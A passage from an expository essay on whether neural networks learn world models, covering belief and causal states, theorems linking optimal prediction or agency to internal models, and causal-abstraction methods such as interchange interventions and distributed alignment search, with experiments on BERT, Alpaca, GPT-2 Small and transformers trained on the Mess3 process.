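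A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the emitted symbols. The process itself is in either A or B, even when the belief is 0.74. To fit beliefs into Li and colleagues' diagram, W must consist of whole runs of the process, including the emitted symbols, because the hidden state alone doesn't determine the belief.

Prediction also requires distinguishing between hidden states only when the difference affects the observations. If A and B both emitted a 1 with probability 0.5, the process would still switch between them, but the symbols would look like tosses of a fair coin. There would be one causal state, and a perfect predictor could ignore the hidden state. So even a network that predicts perfectly may not represent every distinction between the hidden states of the process that produced its data.

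### The next output and the whole future

In the two-state process, the next symbol's probability determines the belief. If b is the probability of state A and p is the probability of a 1, then p = 0.2 + 0.6b, so b = (p − 0.2)/0.6. Any network that outputs the right value of p has therefore computed b up to a linear function. This guarantees that the belief is available at the output, so it isn't emergent in Li and colleagues' sense. Shai and colleagues point out that the processes on which they trained transformers have a similar property, because each component's next-symbol distribution determines the belief about that component.

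The ring counter is different because its yes-or-no output is the same for cells 1 and 2. Two steps later, a counter that was on cell 2 is on cell 0, where the output is yes, but one that was on cell 1 is on cell 3, where the output is still no. The number of cells a predictor must distinguish depends on how far ahead it has to predict.

| Further moves to allow for | Cells that a predictor may merge |
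|---|---|
| none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| up to one | 1 and 2 |
| up to two, or more | none |

The *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, generalizes this example. For any rule that assigns yes or no to strings, two strings u and v are equivalent if the rule gives uw and vw the same answer for every continuation w. A machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time can apply the rule correctly to all strings exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings. The smallest such machine has one state per class and is unique except for the names of its states.

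To see why, suppose a correct machine is in the same state after reading u and after reading v. It then gives the same answer after every continuation, so u and v are equivalent. Strings from different classes therefore need different states. Conversely, the classes can themselves serve as states, since adding the same symbol to two equivalent strings leaves them equivalent. Causal states extend the same idea to random processes, with probabilities of futures in place of answers, and Shalizi and Crutchfield prove the matching fact that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. (Researchers have since built tests of language models on the Myhill–Nerode theorem.)

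Looking further ahead also splits the groups for random processes. Shalizi and Crutchfield first group pasts that give the same forecast for the next symbol, then split these groups by their forecasts for the next two symbols, the next three, and so on, with the causal states as the limit of this splitting. They stress that the causal states are the smallest sufficient summary only when the goal is to predict futures of every length. If two pasts give the same forecast for the next ten symbols and differ only after that, a summary that merges them predicts those ten symbols as well as the causal states do and needs less memory.

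Language models learn by predicting the next token, but any predictor that gives the right probabilities for the next token after every possible past also gives the right probabilities for longer futures, since P(ab | past) = P(a | past) × P(b | past, a). This is a property of the function across many inputs, so it doesn't imply that the activations on a single input contain the whole forecast.

In a recurrent network, every later output depends on the past only through the current activations. If the network is to answer correctly whatever symbols follow, these activations must be sufficient for the whole future, so the causal state factors through them. For the ring counter, this requires at least four different sets of activations. A transformer can also use the activations of earlier tokens at each new step, so its activations at the last token need to support only the next output. If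 the cell matters two moves later, the transformer can recompute it then by counting the earlier bits again.

### Why optimal outputs leave the encoding open

Even when the outputs do require a certain state, they don't determine how the activations encode it. Let T be any invertible function on Z. Then

f = f2∘f1 = (f2∘T⁻¹)∘(T∘f1)

The network on the right scrambles its activations with T and unscrambles them before computing the output, so it gives the same answers on every input. If T is complicated enough, no linear probe can read from the scrambled activations what one could read from the original activations. A particular architecture may be unable to compute T, but the optimality of the outputs doesn't rule T out.

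Even without deliberate scrambling, the choice of code affects what a linear probe can find. Suppose two independent copies of the two-state process run side by side, and let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second copies are in state A. A network could store only a and b, or it could store the probabilities of the four joint states, which are ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and (1 − a)(1 − b). Each code determines the other, so both support the same predictions. But the probability that both copies are in state A is ab, which isn't a linear function of a and b, so a linear probe can recover it exactly from the joint code but not from the two-number code.

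Shai and colleagues derive this difference for the general case. For five independent components with three-dimensional states, the joint code varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the separate code in only 10. The separate code loses nothing if the components remain independent given the observed symbols, but otherwise it discards correlations that could improve the forecast. Ehrlich and colleagues extend the result to two agents that respond to each other's actions. If each agent has three memory states and one agent has three possible actions, the joint code needs 26 dimensions and the separate code 10. Experiments have found belief states in the activations of trained transformers, but optimality alone could not have predicted how the transformers would encode them.

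### A preference for simple functions

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) investigate whether a preference for simple functions could determine the encoding. In their framework the world consists of d hidden bits, z, each −1 or 1. The data are x = ψ(z), where ψ is an invertible function, so the data completely determine the hidden bits. For the ring counter, z would have to record every move and not just the final cell. A representation Φ learns the world model up to a class of transformations if Φ(x) = T(z) for some T in that class. The class has to be small, because if it contained every invertible function, any lossless recoding of the data would qualify.

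Identifying the true hidden variables from data requires some preference among solutions. Zhang and colleagues cite a known result that an invertible function can always turn continuous hidden variables into independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Rotating these variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so rotating them and then inverting the function gives new variables with the same distribution as the true ones. The new variables fit the data equally well.

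Zhang and colleagues study a preference for functions of low *degree*. Every function of bits with values −1 and 1 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of those bits, each with a coefficient. The degree is the number of bits in the largest product. For instance, x1 + x2 has degree 1, and x1x2, which is 1 when the two bits agree and −1 when they differ, has degree 2. Suppose a network computes a representation Φ and then a function g of it. The network has a low-degree bias if it minimizes the sum of the degrees of all the outputs of Φ and g.

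For a single task, the bias never favours computing a representation first, because solving the task directly is at least as simple. With many tasks, the complexity of Φ counts only once, and every task that becomes simpler given Φ reduces the total. A shared representation is simpler overall when these reductions add up to more than d². Zhang and colleagues regard next-token prediction as a large number of tasks at once, which would make language models a case of this kind.

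Which representation gives the lower degree depends on the task. Suppose there are two hidden bits, z1 and z2, each equal to 1 or −1. A second representation, with u1 = z1 and u2 = z1z2, holds the same information, since z2 = u1u2. Reporting z2 has degree 1 in the true bits and degree 2 in the second representation, while the degrees are reversed for reporting whether z1 and z2 agree. Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions, these differences cancel out, so every invertible representation has the same average degree as the number of tasks grows.

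Their main theorem assumes that simple tasks are somewhat more common. Each task is a function of the hidden bits, drawn uniformly from those with degree at most k, where k is first drawn from 1 to d and each value has positive probability. Suppose that Φ and g have the lowest total cost among all pairs that solve every task exactly. Then, as the number of tasks goes to infinity, Φ consists of the true hidden bits, up to order and sign. With two bits, for example, a typical task of degree 1 is a + bz1 + cz2, which becomes a + bu1 + cu1u2 on the rival representation and so has degree 2. A typical task of degree 2 has degree 2 on both representations, so the simple tasks give the true bits the lower total cost.

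This conclusion is much stronger than the one about causal states, because each hidden bit is now a single coordinate of the representation, up to its sign. It also requires much stronger assumptions. The theorem describes the lowest-degree solution, which training may not find. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that many kinds of networks tend towards low-degree functions, but that doesn't mean they minimize degree exactly.

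They also acknowledge as a limitation that tasks of degree 1 must have positive probability, since this makes the hidden variables appear in the outputs. They conjecture that many settings don't need this condition. With enough degree-1 tasks, a linear function of the answers gives all the hidden bits. If Li and colleagues' h may be any linear function, the recovered world model is then not emergent.

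The result also depends on architecture. Degree measures how hard it is to build functions from products of bits, but some networks may build functions more easily from other components. The theorem still holds if changing the components leaves every degree the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some other components, the simplest representation mixes the hidden bits so that recovering them requires higher-degree functions.

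Networks that fit polynomials illustrate the point. Standard networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, did badly outside the range of the training data. Replacing half of these units with ones that output their input unchanged or squared improved the fit there considerably. The same change reduced a transformer's errors in predicting how objects with unfamiliar sizes and speeds move, although both versions had almost no error on the training data. These results measure error on new inputs, so they are more direct evidence that architecture matters than that the networks recover hidden variables.

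### Models from good control

Related claims start from success in controlling a system. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Suppose a regulator sees whether a system is in state 0 or 1 and responds with 0 or 1, and the outcome is whether the two numbers match. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator must either always copy the state or always choose the other number. Either way, each state gets its own response, and in this sense the regulator is a model of the system.

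Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem establishes much less than the slogan. They say it shows, under several strong assumptions, that an agent that minimizes the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, a rule for choosing actions without randomness. Calling this policy a model is an interpretation, under which even a policy that takes the same action in every state counts as a model. If the outcome in the example depended only on the regulator's number, "always choose 0" would be a perfect policy but contain no information about the system. Even the copying regulator receives the state as its input, so its model isn't learned in Li and colleagues' terms.

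Richens and colleagues prove a different theorem, about agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and at least two actions. Its rules don't change over time. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between such sequences. The agent has a deterministic policy, and for every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

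|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this bound is about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501.

The proof extracts P from the agent's choices. Suppose a button works with probability 0.7, and the agent must press it ten times. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, with the button working at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action shows which one it has chosen. For r = 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65 and is the better choice. For r = 7, "at most seven" is better, with a probability of 0.62. An optimal agent therefore switches at r = 7, and dividing 7 by 10 gives the estimate 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

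Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for the immediate result of its next action, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The ring counter showed the same contrast, since a predictor needed the cell only if it had to make predictions about later moves.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals, which suggests that good average performance can be enough in simple environments.

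The algorithm recovers this model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues emphasize that it needs only the policy, and that they don't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. They add that the activations must also encode the model, since the policy is a function of them. The activations do contain that information, but only across many different goals taken together, because a single choice shows only which of two alternatives the agent prefers, and the algorithm works out the probabilities from many choices. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem.

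The theorem also differs from Li and colleagues' definition because it concerns transition probabilities, which are fixed rules, while their M varies from input to input. The agent in the theorem sees the state directly, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a network can infer a state that its input only partly reveals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe the state. For random policies, δ must be less than one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that, for deterministic agents, choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

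The extension to hidden states doesn't show that the agent tracks those states. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. After its first action, moving at random is optimal, since the agent will eventually reach the required state and nothing penalizes delay. This policy works even if every state looks the same. The agent's first choice still depends on the transition probabilities, but afterwards it can ignore its observations, so it doesn't need a belief about which state it is in. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false, and that if the goals referred to observations instead of states, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

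## Causal abstraction and tests by intervention

Like the lookup network with idle activations, a ring-counter network can store the cell without using it. Suppose a network for four-bit strings has five activations at Z. Four are the same as in the tracking network. The fifth is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if no, and f1 computes it directly from the bits, separately from the other four. The output depends only on the fifth activation. We call this the *bypass network* because the answer bypasses the stored cell.

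Recording the bypass network's activations can't reveal that the position is idle. Suppose g reads the cell from the first four activations, and φ2 is the usual rule, "yes for cell 0, no for the others". On each of the sixteen strings, the fifth activation is 1 exactly when the counter is on cell 0, so the output equals φ2(g(z)). The causal equation therefore holds for all the activations that inputs produce. But it fails if an experimenter sets the first four activations to cell 0 and leaves the fifth at 0, because φ2∘g then gives yes and the network outputs no. Li and colleagues require the equation to hold for every activation in Z, which excludes this readout, but their requirement doesn't specify which altered activations to try. Causal abstraction provides a procedure for choosing them and an algorithm for predicting what should happen.

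### Causal models and constructive abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of values and a *mechanism*, a function that computes the variable's value from the others. The counter's algorithm has six variables: four bits, the cell C and the answer A. The mechanism for C sets it to the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by four, and the mechanism for A returns yes if C is 0. A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for each activation and mechanisms given by its weights.

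An intervention replaces some mechanisms with constants. For example, setting C to 0 while the bits are 1100 changes A to yes and leaves the bits unchanged.

Now take a low-level model L, such as a network, and a high-level model H, such as the counter's algorithm. A function τ translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. In a definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues adapt from a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, H is an *exact transformation* of L if this diagram commutes for every intervention that ω translates:

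```
 intervention on L ---- run L ----> values in L
        |                                |
      ω |                                | τ
        v                                v
 intervention on H ---- run H ----> values in H
```

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

*Constructive abstraction*, which Beckers and Halpern among others made explicit in 2019, adds to exact transformation the requirement that each variable of H have its own group of variables in L. The groups don't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them. Each group has a map that translates its values into values of the corresponding high-level variable, and these maps together make up τ. In the tracking network, C's group consists of the four activations, and its map sends the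 pattern with only the third activation on to C = 2.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues break every such translation into three steps: dropping the low-level variables outside the groups, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that have the same meaning. In the bypass network, the first step causes the problem. It removes the fifth activation as a separate variable, so the output depends directly on the bits and setting C has no effect on A.

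Constructive abstraction is more lenient than the requirement of Li and colleagues because its maps need not cover every pattern of activations. With the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, even the tracking network violates their causal equation at some patterns that never occur. If all four activations are off, the readout gives 0 and φ2 predicts yes, but the network outputs no. A constructive abstraction can avoid this problem by leaving the pattern without a translation. The problem also disappears if M is the list of four activations instead of a single number.

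### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* uses only values that the network produces. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, records the activations in one variable's group, and then runs the network on a base input, replacing that group's activations with the recorded ones. The experimenter then makes the same exchange in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

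With 1100 as the base and 1111 as the source, the algorithm's cell changes from 2 to 0, so its answer should change from no to yes.

| | Cell after the exchange | Fifth activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0 | – | yes |
| Tracking network | 0 | – | yes |
| Bypass network | 0 | 0, from the base | no |

The exchange creates a combination in the bypass network that no input produces, a counter on cell 0 with the answer "no", and this reveals that the position is idle.

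The tracking network's success is less impressive than it looks, because its four activations are the whole of Z. After the exchange, f2 receives the same input as it would on 1111. Replacing a full cut makes any network produce its output on the source. The lookup network would also pass if C's group contained all sixteen of its activations and C's map listed the cell for each string, because constructive abstraction doesn't require simple maps.

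The test is stronger when the intervention leaves part of the cut unchanged. Take the case where the tracking network has a second output that repeats the first bit, the base is 0110 and the source is 1111. Exchanging only the activations for the cell should give yes and 0, the base's first bit. Replacing all sixteen activations of a lookup network instead gives yes and 1, the source's first bit.

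An experimenter also can't tell from a yes-or-no output whether a variable stands for the cell or for the answer. If the experimenter exchanges only the fifth activation of the bypass network, the network outputs the source's answer every time, as the algorithm does when C is exchanged. To show that a group of activations stands for the cell, the experimenter needs to test effects that depend on more than the current answer. In a network that reads one bit at a time, the experimenter could take 1100 as the base (cell 2) and 1000 as the source (cell 1), exchange the activations, and continue with 111. A counter on cell 1 then reaches cell 0 and the answer is yes, while one on cell 2 reaches cell 1 and the answer is no. An activation that stored only the current answer would have the same value in both runs, so exchanging it would change nothing.

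*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Sixteen strings make 256 pairs of base and source. The tracking network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. The bypass network still outputs the base's answer after an exchange of the cell activations, so it agrees with the algorithm only when the base and the source have the same answer. Two strings have the answer yes and fourteen have no, so the bypass network agrees on 2 × 2 + 14 × 14 = 200 pairs, or 78 percent, and fails on the other 56. IIA can therefore be 78 percent even for a variable that the network does not use. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary input-output accuracy.

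An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. Exchanging each variable with probability 0.5 tests a different claim from exchanging each with probability 0.1, because the resulting changes are much more severe.

Asiaee also bounds the sampling error in IIA. For n independent exchanges, the measured IIA lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. By this bound, getting within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 4,600 exchanges. The guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, so Asiaee provides wider intervals that remain valid in that case. Researchers can also search for failures by sampling suspicious interventions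 more often, provided they reweight the results. In tests on digit classifiers and on the language model GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. More exchanges don't correct for a badly chosen distribution, and would only measure the bypass network's 78 percent more precisely.

### Distributed alignment search

So far each variable has had its own activations, but networks often spread a variable across many activations that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes whether two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. It has two activations:

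h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°, h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The output is "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The algorithm stores the two inputs as separate variables and then combines them.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the experimenter exchanges the variable for the first input. The algorithm now has two 1s, so it returns "true". In the network, the base gives the activations (−0.34, 0.94) and the source gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing h1 alone gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false", which doesn't match the algorithm. However, the activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates them back, replaces the first coordinate and rotates the result forward again, the activations are (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The algorithm therefore describes this network, but its variables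 lie along directions rotated 20 degrees from the axes of the individual activations.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions by training. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy. Each training step works as follows.

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record both lists of activations at the chosen layer.
2. Multiply each list by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and perhaps reflects) it. R is the alignment map.
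3. In the rotated base, replace the first k coordinates with those of the rotated source.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding exchange, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

The altered activations are

z′ = R⁻¹(P0 R z_base + P1 R z_source)

where P1 keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P0 does the opposite. The training objective is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which is low when the network gives high probability to the algorithm's answer. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout.

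When k is 1, the chosen subspace is a single direction v of length 1, and the formula becomes

z′ = z_base + (v·z_source − v·z_base) v

Here the exchange sets the linear readout v·z to its value on the source and leaves the activations unchanged in every direction perpendicular to v. R is fitted to the effects of exchanges, rather than to labels for the activations as a probe is.

### Experiments on equality and prices

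Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied the method to a small network trained on *hierarchical equality*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, the answer is true for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but false for A, B, C, C. Each object was a random vector, and the trained network was always right, even on new vectors.

They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second stores only whether the left pair matches. The third stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm in a network with 16 units per layer.

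| Stored variables | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The exchanges distinguished the three algorithms, which the network's behaviour could not have done. They also located the two comparisons in the first layer. By the second, the network had probably begun to combine them. A search restricted to groups of whole neurons found at most 60 percent for the first algorithm, so looking only at individual neurons would have missed the structure. The figures may be somewhat too high, because they are the best of three training runs and the researchers measured them on the data they used to fit R.

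A subspace that appears to represent a comparison might only store the objects, leaving later layers to compare them. To check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the left pair to look for the first object's identity. The IIA was 51 percent, about chance, so the network had kept the relation but not the object's identity.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Distributed alignment search found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable recording whether one word entails the other. But this subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98 percent, so it stored the two words rather than the entailment relation between them.

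In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) then applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt contained an instruction to say yes only if an item's price was between two stated amounts, for instance 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by the price. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. In their version of the method, training also determines the number of dimensions for each variable. They tested four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

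| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% |
| The pair of limits as a single item | 72% |

With random rotations, the first two algorithms scored about 50 percent and the last two about 60, so the first two's lead is larger than it appears in the table. The matching variables took up only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions. The two comparisons were clearest at tokens shortly after the price, around the tenth of the 32 layers, and the model seemed to copy them to the final token in later layers.

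Wu and colleagues also tested whether the alignment carried over to new prompts. They fitted R for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then used it unchanged for prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, where the IIA was 95 percent. The IIA was 83 percent both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On a model with random weights, the search found alignments with an IIA of up to 69 percent, compared with 66 percent for always choosing the most frequent label. All of these alignments fell to 0 percent on the transfer tests.

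On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was still 71 percent, which suggests that Alpaca made the same comparisons and narrowly missed the right output. Wu and colleagues caution that an IIA of 100 percent would identify one correct description of the network, perhaps among several. They add that a low score doesn't show that the network lacks an algorithm, because the variables may be stored nonlinearly or nobody may have proposed the right algorithm.

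### How causal abstraction relates to world models

The two frameworks share most of their right-hand side, the part that runs from the activations to the output.

| World-model definition | Causal abstraction | Ring counter |
|---|---|---|
| M | the values of a high-level variable | the cell |
| readout g | the alignment map, then a translation of the variable's coordinates | weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
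| φ2 | the mechanism for the algorithm's output | yes for cell 0 only |
| h | the translation of the network's output | leaves the answer unchanged |
| W and φ1 | no counterpart | the runs, and the cell where each one ends |
| "learned" and "emergent" | no counterpart | whether the bits or the answer easily give the cell |

A readout discards everything except M, so it doesn't determine how to change M while leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. An alignment map is invertible and keeps the other coordinates, so an experimenter can change M and then reconstruct the full activations.

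Causal abstraction doesn't require a world W. The algorithm's mechanism for C starts from the bits, whereas φ1 starts from the run that produced them. This makes little difference for the ring counter, since the bits record the whole run. But if a network and an algorithm both computed the same wrong belief about a hidden state, and used it in the same way to predict the next symbol, every exchange would still succeed. A high-level variable may also have nothing to do with a hidden process. For example, "above the lower limit" is a step in Alpaca's calculation, not a state of whatever produced the prompt.

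IIA also doesn't measure whether a variable was hard to obtain. With three-bit strings, the cell is the sum of the bits, so a network that tracks it can pass every exchange even though its world model isn't learned. A high IIA doesn't show that a variable is emergent either, since the variable may be the answer itself, one layer before the output. The search for word identities inside BERT comes closest to testing whether a variable is learned, because it checks whether the network has merely kept its input.

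However, the world-model definition specifies a state but not the algorithm that computes it. One tracking network might count all the 1s and take the remainder after dividing by four, while another moves a marker around the ring one bit at a time. If both end with the same four activations at Z, both contain the same M. An algorithm with a separate variable for the cell after each bit would describe only the second network, and exchanging activations at earlier layers could show this.

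Researchers haven't settled on one definition of causal abstraction either. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) expresses several existing definitions in a common form, including constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and distributed alignments. Under each definition, you must get the same result whether you translate the low-level values and then answer a question with the algorithm, or answer the corresponding question with the network and then translate the answer. The paper also proposes a stronger kind of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the algorithm must match its own part of the network. The equation h∘f2 = φ2∘g has this form, with φ2 as the mechanism and f2 as the part of the network. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stronger condition.

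### Finding the inputs on which an interpretation holds

An algorithm with an IIA of 80 percent could be slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and useless for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to tell these cases apart.

The method first discards inputs that the network gets wrong and finds an alignment by any standard technique. It then performs exchanges between every pair of remaining inputs and connects the pair if the network matches the algorithm in both directions, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. In the resulting graph, the interpretation holds without exception on any set of inputs that are all connected to each other. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so the method builds up large sets step by step and accepts them if at least 98 percent of their pairs are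 connected. Finally, a classifier learns to predict which set, or *bucket*, a new input belongs to.

In one test, GPT-2 Small learned a logical rule about six tokens. The right answer is true if two facts about the tokens, o1 and o2, both hold, or if a third fact, o3, holds. Li, Tan and colleagues deliberately aligned the final answer with activations at a token before the last one and got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78 percent. In the main bucket of inputs, o1 and o2 never held together, so the answer was true exactly when o3 held. These activations evidently carried o3 and not the full answer. If each fact holds independently half the time, activations that carried only o3 should give an IIA of 81 percent, close to the measured figure.

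They used the low scores to find what was missing from their first algorithm. They then added "o1 and o2" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated o1 from o2. This gave them the full structure of the rule as the network computes it, and excluded another formula with the same answers, "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

A bucket can also have a high IIA but provide no evidence. In the bypass network, the method connects all strings with the same answer, because exchanging the cell between them correctly changes nothing. It therefore puts fourteen of the sixteen strings into a bucket with an IIA of 100 percent, although the network never uses the cell. The second bucket in the logic task has a similar weakness, because o1 and o2 always hold together there. The answer is therefore always true, and exchanging it should never have an effect.

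Li and colleagues' definition of a causal world model excludes such cases by requiring the relevant aspect of the output to vary. For a *local* world model, it must vary within the chosen subset. The fourteen strings fail this condition because their answer is always no. The main bucket in the logic task meets it because o3 is sometimes true and sometimes false.

A test on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, also produced a bucket with real variation. The prompt listed ten people, each filling a container with a liquid, and ended with a question about who had filled a particular container. The proposed algorithm finds the container's position in the list and retrieves the name at that position. Only 24 percent of pairs were connected, but one bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three positions and the last, and the other mainly of questions about the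 positions between them. Sorting new prompts by position alone gave an IIA of 90 percent, and sorting them by features of the network's activations raised it to 98 percent. The positional algorithm therefore describes how the model answers questions about the ends of the list well, but it describes the middle poorly.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were weaker. Li, Tan and colleagues looked for a subspace that represents the language people speak in a given city and doesn't affect other facts about the city. On new cities the IIA was 14.3 percent. The method found an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, and exchanges within each had an IIA of about 98 percent, but exchanging English for English shouldn't change the answer. Exchanges between languages mostly failed. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups and doesn't represent language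 in general. I would add that the scores within each group are no evidence of even a local representation, for the same reason as in the bypass network.

A local world model holds on a subset W′ of the world's states, which a researcher can specify before looking at the network, whereas a bucket is a set of inputs that the researcher selects because the exchanges succeeded. Some of a bucket's apparent success may therefore be luck, and testing the classifier on new inputs guards against this. If the classifier also yields a plain description, such as "the first three positions and the last", the researcher can translate the bucket into a subset of world states and check the remaining conditions there. Li, Tan and colleagues caution that the method still needs someone to propose an algorithm, and that they have tried it mostly on algorithms with a single variable. With several interacting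 variables, large buckets may be much harder to find.

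## Experiments on random processes whose states are known

Optimal prediction requires certain information about the past but does not determine how a trained network encodes it. Researchers can look for the encoding directly if they choose the data-generating process themselves. They generate sequences of symbols from a small random process and train a network to predict each next symbol. The network receives only the symbols. Because the researchers know the process, they can calculate the belief state after every sequence and fit a linear function from the network's activations to the belief states. They usually report R², the share of the variance in the belief states that this function reproduces. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

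In Li and colleagues' terms, W consists of whole runs of the process, α deletes the hidden states, M is the belief and φ1 is the formula for updating it. The formula is exact, and the researchers fix it before they look at the network, whereas φ1 is vague for a living room or a reviewer's mood. They can also calculate the lowest possible prediction error, so they can check that a network predicts well before they study how. We call M *readable* if a linear function of the activations gives M, and readability is the first condition of the definition. M may also be learned, emergent or causal, and the studies differ in how many of these properties they test.

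### Mess3 and its fractal of beliefs

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) first applied this method to transformers. Its main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step the process stays in its state or moves to another, then emits a symbol that usually matches its current state. In one version, which Ehrlich and colleagues later used, it stays with probability 0.9 and emits the matching symbol with probability 0.85. Call the states and their symbols A, B and C, and suppose a predictor starts by giving the three states equal probability. After the symbol A, the predictor's belief is 0.85 for state A and 0.075 for each of the others. A second A raises the probability of state A to 0.97. If the second symbol is B instead, the belief becomes 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C.

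Any two of three probabilities that add up to 1 determine the third, so each belief is a point in a triangle, called the *belief simplex*. Each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol has its own rule for updating the belief, and each rule maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Applying the rules repeatedly gives copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

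Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations in the transformer's final layer for every input and position, then fitted a linear function from these activations to the beliefs. Its outputs closely matched the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal but breaks its connection to the sequences, the fitted function mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. A function fitted to 20 percent of the data worked about equally well on the other 80 percent. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the prediction error fell.

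The belief is therefore readable, and the improvement during training is some evidence that it is learned. The next symbol's probabilities determine the belief, so it isn't emergent. In the version above, the next symbol is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659b, where b is the probability of state A, so a linear function of the output gives b. This doesn't guarantee a linear fit to the activations. A transformer computes its probabilities by exponentiating linear functions of its last activations and rescaling the results, so a quantity that is linear in the probabilities need not be linear in the activations. Shai and colleagues made no interventions, and they say they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updates.

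### Beliefs that the next symbol does not reveal

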